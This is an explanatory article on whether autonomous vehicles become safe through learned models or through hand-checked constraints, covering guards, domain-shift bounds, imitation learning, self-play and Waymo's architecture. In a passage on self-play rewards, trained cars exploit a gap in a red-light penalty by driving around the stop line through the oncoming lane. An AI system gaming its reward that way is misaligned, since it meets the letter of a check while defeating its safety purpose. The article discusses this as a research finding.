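# Learned or constrained: two routes to safe autonomous systems

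## The two routes and the terms of the debate

Autonomous vehicles are cars, aircraft and other machines that drive or fly themselves for some or all of a journey. Their builders disagree about what makes them safe. Those who take the learned route train models on recorded and simulated scenarios, usually with several kinds of sensor, and expect safe behaviour to come mainly from that training. Those who take the constrained route limit what AI may do and put safety-critical decisions into rules or formulas that engineers can check.

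### A person steps out from behind a van

A self-driving car is travelling along a city street at 25 mph. Someone behind a van at the kerb, hidden from all the car's sensors, is about to step into the road.

The software in such a car usually has two main parts, perception and a planner. Perception estimates what is around the vehicle, such as the van, the kerb and the oncoming traffic. It often uses sensor fusion, which combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into one picture of the surroundings, called the world model. The planner then chooses the path and speed. Some developers replace both with an end-to-end model, which they train as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands.

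On the learned route, the model learns its response to the van from examples. Careful drivers slow down beside parked vans, and if the training recordings include enough of this, the model may slow down too before anybody appears. It may also respond to cues nobody would have written a rule for, such as feet visible under the van. Once the person comes into view, the model brakes or steers away, much as in similar training scenes. However, the engineers cannot point to a line of code that guarantees any of this.

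On the constrained route, engineers write down the response. A car needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*b* to stop, where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before it brakes and *b* is the rate at which it then slows. With half a second of delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 14.5 metres at 25 mph. If the edge of the van is 7 metres ahead, a rule that the car must always be able to stop before that edge limits it to 7 metres per second, or just under 16 mph. The car can follow this rule without recognising a person. Applied literally, though, the rule would stop the car beside every parked vehicle, because the distance to the edge shrinks to zero as the car approaches. So the engineers must also write down how suddenly a person may reasonably appear, and the rule protects people only as far as that assumption holds.

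The same rule can serve as a guard for a learned planner. A guard is a separate component that checks the planner's proposals while the system runs and blocks or replaces any that break a safety condition. The operator can also avoid the scene by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of place, speed, weather and traffic for which the builders designed the system. For instance, the operator could exclude streets near schools at drop-off time.

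Engineers can test how a new planner would handle the van by comparing its output with a recording of a human driver. But if the planner brakes sooner than the human did, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. In a closed-loop test, on a track or in a simulator, the system's actions change what follows. If it brakes sooner, the car reaches the van later and more slowly, and the traffic behind it has to respond.

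A scene like this took place in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo robotaxi with nobody aboard struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school. Waymo writes in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the child came out from behind a tall SUV, that its system detected the child immediately, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, Waymo also claims that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

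That comparison concerns the response to a child already in view. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened an investigation by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked whether the car had exercised appropriate caution before then, given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. The posted limit does not settle that question, because a guard that enforced it would have allowed 17 mph where the collision happened. That spot was in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary notice from the federal accident investigators.

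### Deterministic, predictable, constrained

People who argue about the two routes often use these three words interchangeably. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. A neural network is a very large formula whose numerical weights come from training. Once engineers freeze the weights, it is deterministic too, provided that they add no random sampling and the hardware does the arithmetic in the same order each time.

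A predictable system is one whose behaviour people can foresee. Frozen networks are often unpredictable in this sense. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, reproduces a well-known example. Researchers altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that the two versions look identical to a person, and AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, classified the altered one as an ostrich. The network is deterministic, so it will give the same wrong answer every time, but that doesn't help people foresee the error.

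A system *f* is constrained if its output *f*(*x*) lies in an allowed set *S* for every input *x*. Software that caps the commanded speed at 15 mph is constrained even if the planner chooses speeds at random. A system is deterministic if each input has exactly one output. Predictability has no equally simple definition because it depends on who is predicting.

Hand-written rules do not make a system predictable either. The "expert systems" of the 1980s drew conclusions from large collections of rules. They died out partly because rules that were reasonable individually could be inconsistent or incomplete together, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recall in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*.

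The National Academies' committee uses "deterministic" loosely in its chapter on system engineering, which contrasts "deterministic systems", for which redundancy and formal verification help, with systems that contain machine learning. A frozen network troubles safety engineers because they cannot foresee its output. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that participants in an April 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, described assurance as a search for predictable behaviour. The participants found that this was difficult with learned models because nobody yet has an adequate theory of how they operate. A constraint partly substitutes for predictability by letting engineers foresee the limits of each action, even when they cannot foresee the action itself. Its value depends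 on whether those limits exclude the harm, and a car capped at 15 mph can still hit somebody.

### The case for each route

The best argument for learning is that nobody can list in advance everything a vehicle may meet on the street. Public roads are what the National Academies committee calls an open world, with novel vehicles, obstacles and behaviour, rather than a closed world that is fully mapped and modelled. Rules cover only the situations their writers thought of, while a trained model can respond sensibly to scenes that resemble its examples without matching any of them. Richer perception also tends to detect hazards sooner, which allows gentle braking where a cruder system would have to stop hard. Waymo and Tesla build on this route, and the evidence for it typically compares outcomes with those of a human driver, as the Santa Monica figures do. Troubitsyna and colleagues report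 that some experts at Dagstuhl expected developers to establish the integrity of such systems by experiment for the foreseeable future. Participants also accepted that conventional safeguards around a learned component give up much of its ability to generalise.

Bloomfield and Rushby make the opposing case with arithmetic. Catastrophic failures in airliners must be so rare that nobody expects one in a fleet's entire operational life, or no more than about one in a billion flight hours. If engineers test a system for *n* hours and observe no failure, then without other information, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is only about even. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or about 115,000 years.

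Aircraft makers avoid this because they also understand their designs. If they have strong prior reasons to believe that a system contains no dangerous fault, then *n* hours without failure support a forecast of about 10*n* more. Ten thousand hours of testing can justify the first hundred thousand hours of service, and the service record then justifies the next stage. By the figures the National Academies committee cites for 2022, a person could take a flight every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Bloomfield and Rushby think the tenfold forecast may not apply to learned components, because their developers lack these prior reasons.

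How well the argument applies to cars depends on the safety target. The United States has a little over 10 road deaths per billion miles driven. Showing a rate of one per billion miles by driving alone would take roughly 40 million hours at 25 mph. A thousand cars running day and night could do that in under five years, which is expensive but feasible. However, Bloomfield and Rushby describe a target of 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers as widely accepted. At 100 times better, the same thousand cars would need about 46 years, with no change to the software in that time. Bloomfield and Rushby support this target mainly with a remark by a Volkswagen chief executive about how the public would react, so a reader who would accept a tenfold improvement has less reason to reject evidence from the road.

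The constrained route still has supporters. The Newlines Institute (2026), a policy institute, concluded in a March paper that state-of-the-art machine learning has not met the standard for safety-critical systems, and cited the National Academies in support.

### Trusting the component or trusting what surrounds it

Bloomfield and Rushby frame the disagreement as being about where confidence should rest. From what they call the trustworthiness perspective, developers analyse, test and restrict the AI element until they can claim assurance for the element itself. From the dependability perspective, developers assume little or nothing about the AI element and rely on the architecture around it, above all on guards simple enough for engineers to understand almost completely. Vehicles fall on a continuum between the two, depending on how much their safety arguments rely on the AI. Bloomfield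 and Rushby work near the dependability end but hold that both perspectives are necessary.

Their reason is the difficulty of perception. A drone that must stay inside a set block of airspace is easy to guard because a conventional navigation system can check its position and a conventional guidance system can take over if it strays. On a street, the guard has to locate people, and conventional software can do this only crudely. Several of the architectures that Bloomfield and Rushby compare would handle the person behind the van as follows.

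| Architecture | If perception misses the person once they are in view |
|---|---|
| Learned perception and planner, no guard | Nothing intervenes |
| A guard that checks the plan against the planner's own world model | The guard approves the plan, because the person is missing from that model |
| A conventional backup with its own simple detection and emergency braking | The backup brakes, late and hard |
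| The model-based guard and the backup together | Only the backup helps, though the guard stops other bad plans earlier |
| Two different perception systems feeding one world model, with guard and backup | The second system may supply the person; if not, the backup brakes |

Engineers can assure the backup by conventional means, but it has weaknesses. Collisions ahead are only one kind of hazard; Bloomfield and Rushby mention a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. The backup can also raise false alarms. It may detect an obstruction and brake hard when the planner has correctly identified a cardboard box and is preparing to drive over it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the layers above to be good enough that the backup rarely has to act, as in a nuclear power station, where a control system and a limiting system keep the plant away from conditions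 that would trigger an emergency shutdown.

A second perception system improves safety less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million demands only if their failures were independent.

### The gap between two professions

The National Academies committee, which recorded the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, judged that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot meet the standards of safety engineering. Safety-critical systems are commonly required to have an error rate of 10⁻⁹, while the best image classifier the committee cited was right 97.0 percent of the time on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition.

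The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things. The 97.0 percent comes from a 2019 paper and is based on wrong labels per image, whereas safety engineers usually state the 10⁻⁹ as dangerous failures per hour of operation. A car takes many images of the same pedestrian and can tolerate a wrong label in some of them, but errors in successive images tend to occur together, so the repetition helps less than it would if they were independent. The committee's conclusion does not depend on the exact ratio. The committee wants engineers to build systems that reach the required failure rate even though their learned components cannot, by using additional sensors, fault detection and components that report their own uncertainty.

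Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers work differently. Safety engineers begin with a written specification of each component, while the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), Thomas Dietterich, a member of the committee, explains that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy and safety engineers on the worst case. A model can raise its average by doing well on common scenes at the expense of rare ones, such as a child running out from behind a van. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, told Frueh that safety engineers restrict the domain to achieve a certain performance, whereas machine learning aims for a model that generalises across all environments. Distribution shift, in which the scenes in use differ from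 those in training, is a separate subject.

The National Academies committee acknowledges that restricting the domain does not eliminate the problem. A car approved only for clear weather must be able to detect fog, and if it relies on a learned vision component to do so, that component will also make errors. No amount of data lets a camera see behind another vehicle. In such cases, the committee advises hedging by slowing down, leaving more room, and gathering more data. It calls for a new engineering discipline that draws on both professions, and states that it does not advocate broad public trust in safety-critical systems with machine-learning components.

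### Mixed systems

In practice, engineers choose between the two routes component by component. The typical self-driving architecture that the National Academies committee describes has eight computer-vision components in its perception subsystem. Its fusion software may or may not be learned. Engineers can build its planning and control software with reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or traditional methods, and can combine the two for control. Calling such a car "AI-driven" or "rule-based" leaves out most of what matters for safety.

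It is more informative to ask what each vehicle's builders trained, what they fixed by hand, and what evidence supports each part. The evidence may be a mathematical proof for one component and a few million miles of driving for another. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, participants at Dagstuhl insisted that safety is a property of the whole system, not of any single component, so the evidence about the parts must together support a claim about the whole vehicle. Builders in the eight road and air cases divided the work between training and fixed rules differently, but the same questions apply to all of them.

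## Is a learned system only as good as its training data?

A learned system can outperform people even if, as critics of the learned route often object, it is only as good as its training data. The National Academies committee describes racing drones, trained with reinforcement learning, that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. But on a slightly different track, human champions easily outperformed the drones because the training did not carry over.

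The objection is easier to test as three narrower claims. The first is that a model gets worse when the conditions of use differ from those in training. The second is that it mishandles hazards too rare to appear in its data. The third, which applies to driving and other tasks with many steps, is that a model that copies human drivers will make small errors that carry it into positions where it has no human example to copy.

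### A bound on error under new conditions

Suppose a model *h* classifies images from a car's camera by whether there is a person ahead. Its expected error on the training distribution *S*, written ε(*h*, *S*), is the probability that it misclassifies an image drawn at random from *S*. Its expected error on the operating distribution *T*, the images the camera records in use, is ε(*h*, *T*). Engineers can estimate ε(*h*, *S*) by testing the model on labelled images held back from training. They care more about ε(*h*, *T*), but they may have no labels for images from *T*.

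Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on it. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the number of sample images grows, it is:

ε(*h*, *T*) ≤ ε(*h*, *S*) + *D* + λ

*D* measures the distance between the two distributions. Two versions of the same network with different weights disagree on some fraction of images from *S* and some fraction of images from *T*, and *D* is the largest gap between those fractions for any such pair. The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of the errors on *S* and *T* that a single setting of the weights can achieve.

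For the proof, let *h*\* be the model that achieves λ. On *T*, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on *T* exceeds their rate on *S* by at most *D*. On *S*, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their errors on *S*. Adding these together gives the bound.

Suppose a developer trains the model in a sunny city and wants to use it in a snowy one. The training error is the rate of wrong answers on new images from the sunny city. *D* is large if two networks that agree in sunshine can disagree about a figure in falling snow, because training on sunny images doesn't determine how a network responds to snow. λ depends on whether a single network of this kind could handle both cities.

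The developer can estimate *D* without labelling any snowy images. To estimate a closely related distance, Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The more mistakes it makes, the closer the distributions are. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) cautions that such distances may be hard to estimate in practice because they require searching all the models for the worst case. Estimating λ usually takes at least some labelled data from the new conditions, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020).

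A model can err far less often than the upper bound allows. If the training error is 1 percent, *D* is 30 percent and λ is 2 percent, the model errs on at most 33 percent of snowy images, but it may err on only 1 percent of them. A large *D* means that some pair of models disagrees much more often on snowy images than on the training images, and the developer's model may be the one that is right. The theorem therefore guarantees a low error on snowy images only when *D* and λ are both small.

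A large λ is a more serious problem because more training in the sunny city cannot fix it. No model's error rates in training and in use can add up to less than λ, so a model that errs on 1 percent of the training images must err on at least λ minus 1 percent of the images in use.

### Changed inputs, changed answers and rare events

Snow changes how a person looks in an image, but the car should still stop. The National Academies committee gives medical examples of the same problem: models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines, and models that diagnose pneumonia perform poorly at other hospitals.

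In other cases the input stays the same but the correct answer changes. In most of the United States, a car may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City it generally may not. If nothing in the input reveals the city, no single model can be right in both places. This is why the domain adaptation survey warns that a distance of zero between the inputs may not be enough. Developers can fix this by telling the model where it is or retraining it on the local rules.

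In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, that marks stop signs and yield signs with the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common there, so the researchers treated every line as a yield line. They then tested the cars in CARLA, a driving simulator that penalises cars for not stopping at stop signs. In 62 percent of the 117 stop-sign violations they reviewed, the car had no other vehicle to yield to, so it had broken no rule used in its training. In another 14 percent, the car failed to yield when it should have and created a dangerous situation.

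A hazard can also be in the training distribution but too rare to learn. Suppose a car meets a light aircraft landing on the road once per billion miles. A fleet that records 200 million miles will collect 0.2 examples on average. If the encounters are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of recording none is *e*^(−0.2), or about 0.82. For a 95 percent chance of at least one example, the fleet would have to record about 3 billion miles, and one example may not be enough to learn from.

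A single hazard this rare matters little. Even if the car killed somebody every time it met one, the deaths would come to less than a tenth of the US road death rate. But there may be many such hazards. If there were 1,000 kinds, and a car met each once per billion miles, it would meet one of them about every million miles. The fleet's 200 million miles would contain about 200 examples, covering roughly 180 kinds and missing the other 820. In use, the car would then meet a kind missing from its data about every 1.2 million miles. Five times as much data would raise that only to about 2.7 million miles.

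The bound on average error does not capture this danger. A scene that occurs once in a million miles barely affects the error rate or the distance between distributions, so every term in the bound can be tiny even if the car mishandles all 1,000 hazards. But a car will not necessarily fail in a scene missing from its training data. One that has never met a landing aircraft may still brake for a large object in its path. The arithmetic gives the number of examples but not the failure rate, which depends on how well the model generalises from other scenes.

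### Errors that compound

The bound treats each image as independent of the model's earlier answers, but a planner's outputs affect what it meets next, so its own errors can cause distribution shift. Developers often train planners by imitation learning, in which the model learns to predict what a human driver did in each recorded situation. Suppose such a planner makes a small steering error and the car ends up 20 centimetres to one side. Human drivers are seldom in that position, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover, and another error becomes more likely.

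In 2010, Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) retraces the reasoning. Let ε be the probability of a wrong action at each step while the planner is in situations that the human expert would also get into. The probability that it makes its first error at step *t* is ε(1−ε)^(*t*−1). In the worst case it never recovers, and it loses that step and every later one, which is *H* − *t* + 1 of the run's *H* steps. Summing over all *t* gives an expected loss of no more than about ε*H*², and the loss can never exceed *H*.

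With an error probability of 0.001 and 100 steps, which is ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the quadratic bound is 10 lost steps. The sum itself is about 4.9. If the car recovered immediately from every error, losing one step each time, the expected loss would be ε*H*, or 0.1 steps. The gap grows with the length of the drive. Over a minute, the quadratic bound is 360 steps and the linear figure is 0.6 steps.

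Real cars usually fall between these extremes, since a driver or planner can often steer back from a 20-centimetre drift. Still, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* constructs a task in which the learner's errors unavoidably compound. A low error rate on recordings is therefore weak evidence that a planner will drive well for minutes at a time.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers first train the planner on human driving and then let it drive. A human expert labels each situation it got into with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these examples to the data, retrain on everything collected so far, and repeat. After a few rounds, the data include examples of cars 20 centimetres off their line, with the steering that brings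 them back.

The expected loss then grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) states that, after enough rounds, at least one of the resulting planners is guaranteed to have an expected loss no higher than the expert's plus *uT*ε, plus a constant. Here *T* is the number of steps, ε is the error rate in situations that the planner itself gets into, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert acts from then on. With *u* equal to 1, an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, *uT*ε is 0.1.

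That figure depends on whether recovery is possible. One wrong action does little harm on an empty road, but beside a cyclist it may cause an irreversible collision. If *u* is as large as *T*, the quadratic growth returns. The error rate may also be higher than before, because the planner gets into more varied situations than a careful human.

DAgger also needs an expert to label the planner's mistakes, and letting an unfinished planner make them on a public road is dangerous. Developers can instead use simulation or learn from the moments when a human supervisor takes over. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes such interventions as a training signal that spares developers from labelling every frame by hand. All these methods work by bringing the training distribution closer to the distribution in use, which is what one would expect from the original objection.

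### More data and broader data

The most direct reply to the objection is to collect more driving data. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that end-to-end models trained on millions of hours from large fleets respond appropriately to construction zones, emergency vehicles and unusual pedestrians without being programmed to. They also accept that imitation struggles with rare cases, because examples are sparse and human drivers respond to such cases inconsistently.

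In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation model called SMART on different amounts of human driving from a Waymo dataset. They tested it on 10,000 other nine-second scenes, in which the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements. SMART caused a collision in 25.0 percent of scenes when trained on 10 minutes of data and in 1.6 percent when trained on 52 days. Returns diminished as the data increased. Going from 3 hours to 30 hours roughly halved the collision rate, from 6.9 to 3.3 percent, but halving it again took about forty times as much data.

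More of the same data is also less useful if other road users behave differently from those in the data. In a separate comparison, Cornelisse and colleagues trained planners by trial and error against recorded human traffic. These planners caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of scenes with recorded traffic, and in 0.8 to 1.2 percent when copies of the same planner controlled all the road users.

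Developers can generate scenarios that make rare hazards common, so that a hazard a car meets once per billion miles on the road occurs every hundred miles in a simulator. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a second stage of training, after imitation, in which developers use reinforcement learning on difficult cases from the fleet and on synthetic ones, such as abrupt cut-ins and odd construction layouts. Waymo also relies heavily on simulation to test its cars. However, somebody has to think of the hazard or build a generator that produces it, and the simulation has to be realistic. If a simulated aircraft looks or moves unlike a real one, the real one will still differ from what the system saw in training.

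Another option is to start from a vision-language model pretrained on a very large collection of images and text, from which it has learned to connect the two. Such a model may recognise a light aircraft even if no car in the fleet has encountered one, because aircraft are common in photographs. The rare-event arithmetic is based only on driving data, so it overstates the problem for a car built this way. But the car must also respond correctly to the aircraft. Few photographs show the view from a moving car at night, and even fewer show what a driver should do next.

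### Self-play without human drivers

In self-play, many copies of one planner drive among each other in a simulator and learn by trial and error, so the traffic they learn from improves as they do. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner trained this way at Apple without any recordings of human driving.

The Gigaflow simulator has eight synthetic road maps with 136 kilometres of lanes in total, which the software randomly stretches and reflects. It puts up to 150 road users on a map and gives each a destination. One neural network controls them all, including the cyclists and pedestrians. It earns rewards for reaching destinations and keeping to the lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. Each road user gets different weights on these rewards and penalties, so some drive cautiously,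 others tend to run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The network controls each road user without access to the others' weights, so it has to learn to cope with unpredictable neighbours.

The network drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It needed between 90 million and 1.6 billion kilometres to become reliable at many of the harder manoeuvres, such as merging three streams of traffic into one without lights.

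Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the planner, with no further training, on CARLA and on two benchmarks built from recorded traffic, nuPlan and Waymax. It beat the best previous results on all three, including those of systems designed or trained for a single benchmark. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed all the collisions and judged the planner to be at fault in only five, though they were assessing their own system.

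These results refute the literal version of the objection. The planner used no human driving data, yet it outperformed planners that did, on real road layouts it had not encountered before. The results are weaker evidence about safety on the road. The planner receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, so the tests largely leave out perception. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also acknowledge that they worked only in simulation.

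They report that the planner averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, and compare this with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. But in that test the same planner controlled all the traffic, with settings that prioritised safety and less random noise than in training, so the figure measures how well the planner drives among careful copies of itself.

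Training can leave out people who do not react to the car. In the CARLA results, one in five of the planner's infractions involved a pedestrian or cyclist who darted into the road and did not react to the car's attempt to avoid them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the benchmark, since a planner would have to overfit to such scenes to avoid the collisions. That may be true of how CARLA stages them, but on a real road, a child who runs out from behind a van may also not react to the car.

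Later work suggests that self-play depends heavily on the details of the simulation. Sisask and colleagues used a similar method in the hope of eventually driving in Tartu. Their two models scored about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The models were a tenth of the size and had at most 630 years of simulated experience instead of 9,500, so this was not an exact replication. Still, some failures look like distribution shift. The cars sometimes stopped in the middle of tight turns despite having room to continue, and Sisask and colleagues suspect that the Tartu map had not prepared them for such turns. Earlier versions made no meaningful progress in CARLA until the researchers randomly varied each car's steering and acceleration response by up to 10 percent during training.

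Planners that learn only from each other can also develop habits that don't suit human traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Cornelisse and colleagues found that their self-play planner drove very fast and went through narrow gaps. It caused collisions in 2.1 percent of scenes with recorded human traffic. When they added a penalty for straying too far from an imitation model trained on 30 minutes of human driving, the collision rate fell to 0.7 percent, but the car left the road in 1.4 percent of scenes, up from 0.6 percent.

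The method took more from human traffic than the figure of 30 minutes suggests, because the road layouts, starting positions and destinations also came from Waymo's recordings. A collision in 0.7 percent of nine-second scenes amounts to one every 21 minutes of test traffic, which is far too many for a car on the road.

Researchers have begun to add the missing perception. *SHRED* (2026) describes TerraTransfer, which connects a self-play planner to a pretrained vision model to produce an end-to-end driving model without human demonstrations.

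In self-play, developers design the training distribution instead of recording it. Its coverage depends on their maps, their rewards and how the simulated road users behave. So a looser form of the objection remains, which is that a model is trustworthy only in situations close enough to something in its training, whether recorded or simulated. This version is hard to refute, because its defenders can explain any success by saying that the training distribution was broad enough. It is testable only if somebody specifies the distribution, and what counts as close enough, before the test.

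### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If training cannot cover everything, a car might at least detect that a scene is unfamiliar and slow down. A monitor can check how confident the model is, or how far the image lies from the training images. It can also compare several separately trained models. Models that agree on familiar scenes may disagree on unfamiliar ones, which is the effect *D* measures in the bound.

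No such monitor can detect from the input alone that the correct response has changed. The planner's input for a stop line in CARLA is much like its input for a yield line in Tartu. Models can also be wrong about inputs that they don't register as unusual. The National Academies committee describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers put stickers on stop signs and a vision model classified them as speed limit signs. A monitor that checks for objects outside the known categories would have nothing to flag.

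False alarms are a further difficulty because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose a monitor checks the scene once a second, catches every unfamiliar scene, and raises a false alarm in one check out of 1,000. If the car meets an unfamiliar scene once in 1,000 hours, the monitor will raise about 3,600 false alarms for each genuine one. Its false-alarm rate would have to be one in 3.6 million checks for half of its alarms to be genuine.

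An alarm also has to lead to a sensible action. Before Uber's fatal crash in Arizona in 2018, the perception software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the car braked late. Stopping can also be the wrong action, as it was for the cars that halted in the middle of tight turns in CARLA.

Detection is easier to use away from the road. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe developers who search fleet data for cases where the model was uncertain and then train on those cases. A false alarm wastes some computing time or a reviewer's attention but doesn't make a car brake. However, this improves only the next version of the software, after some car has already met the hazard.

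### What the rule writers foresaw

Supporters of learning can reply that hand-written rules have a similar limit, because they are only as good as their writers' foresight. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that engineers can spend years writing rules for rare cases that human drivers handle intuitively. Fixed rules also contributed to serious crashes involving Uber and Cruise cars.

Self-play is a good example because its rewards are themselves hand-written rules. Sisask and colleagues penalised their simulated cars for crossing a stop line at a red light. On their map, the line covers only the lane that enters the junction. In about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane and so incurred no penalty.

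The other violations occurred because the training penalty and CARLA's rule were different attempts to express the same traffic law. The training penalty applied only to a car that crossed the line on red, while CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

Rules have an advantage when a few measurable quantities capture the danger. A stopping-distance rule works as well for a sofa or a landed aircraft as for a person, if the sensors detect it. Engineers can also read a rule and look for gaps in it, which they cannot do with the weights of a large network. Once Sisask and colleagues had found the gap at the traffic lights, they could propose a simple repair, an extra penalty for driving through the junction on red. But they have not yet found a general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line, and they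 suggest combining self-play with data from human drivers.

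## Waymo: learned driving with cameras, lidar and radar

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now leads the American robotaxi business. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, describes a system that depends heavily on trained models. Waymo also checks the models' output while the car drives, and has several times restricted where the cars may go in response to failures.

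### What each sensor adds

Waymo's cars carry three kinds of sensor because each measures something that the others measure poorly. Cameras record colour and fine detail, so the software can read a sign or tell a red light from a green one, but the software has to infer distance from how things look. Lidar measures distance directly by timing laser pulses to an object and back, and many pulses together build up a three-dimensional outline of the scene. Radar measures speed directly, using the shift in frequency when radio waves bounce off something moving. It also works in the heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view.

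The textbook way to combine two measurements gives more weight to the more precise one. Suppose the radar puts the van at 40 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre, and the camera software puts it at 43 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres. Averaging the two figures, each weighted by one over the square of its error, gives 40.6 metres, with a typical error of about 0.9 metres, slightly less than the radar's alone. If fog makes the camera's estimate much less certain, that estimate has almost no effect on the combined figure.

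Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Sensor Fusion Encoder, a network trained to combine camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects, information about what they are, and embeddings, which are strings of numbers that carry further detail to the rest of the system. The network learns from examples how much weight to give each sensor in different scenes, so engineers do not set the weights by hand.

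### Where fusion can fail

The weighting formula works only if both sensors measured the same object. If the radar echo came from a car at 40 metres and the camera estimate is of a sign at 43 metres, the software will place an object at 40.6 metres, where there is nothing. The sensors must also be synchronised and aligned. At 65 mph, a delay of 50 milliseconds between two sensors shifts one picture against the other by about 1.5 metres, the distance the car travels in that time. A camera aimed half a degree off misplaces an object 100 metres away by almost 90 centimetres.

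The gain in precision also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. Spray from a lorry can dirty the cameras and scatter the lidar's pulses at the same moment. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event makes several supposedly independent components fail together. If the lidar rarely failed in the training recordings, a network with a learned encoder also had few chances to learn how to manage without it.

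Extra sensors help least with interpreting a scene. Cameras, lidar and radar can all give the same position for every traffic cone, and the software can still fail to recognize that the lane is closed. The part of Waymo's system that interprets unusual scenes uses camera data, so lidar and radar give it little backup.

### The map as a further input

The cars also have a high-definition map, which gives them a detailed layout of the road before they arrive. Thirumalai describes it as another input, like a memory, that helps in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Because the map already covers the permanent layout, the car's computer can focus its processing on what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

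A map can also be out of date. It may show a closed ramp as open until somebody updates it, and the car then has to detect the closure signs itself. Waymo says an AI-driven mapping system keeps its maps continuously up to date. Engineers can also use the map as a constraint by excluding roads they don't want the cars to use.

### From many modules to a few large models

Early self-driving systems used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. Thirumalai writes that this arrangement became impossible to maintain as the systems grew. Waymo moved to a few large models so that they would learn what matters in a scene from data rather than rely on its engineers' assumptions.

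The resulting Waymo Foundation Model has three main parts. The Sensor Fusion Encoder supports quick reactions. A vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini handles scenes that call for wider knowledge. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for instance, the lane past it may be clear, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Thirumalai concedes that such models are too slow for real-time control and represent space poorly, so Waymo uses them only for hints. The encoder and the vision-language model both feed a World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car.

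In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 talk from Waymo, Vanhoucke describes one way to make these predictions. The MotionLM model predicts a path as a sequence of small movements, much as a language model predicts text as a sequence of words. It can predict the paths of several road users jointly. Vanhoucke reports that performance improves with the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power available while it runs. This is compatible with the diminishing returns that Cornelisse and colleagues measured.

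Like the end-to-end models Waymo criticises, its own system is trained by passing corrections backwards through the whole chain. But its parts also exchange a readable description of the scene, including objects, their attributes and the road layout. Software can check a proposed path against this description, simulate traffic from it efficiently and use it to score the driving. A pure end-to-end model has no such description, so engineers struggle to work out how it reached a decision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai says that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car, unlike a chatbot, offers no chance to refresh and try again.

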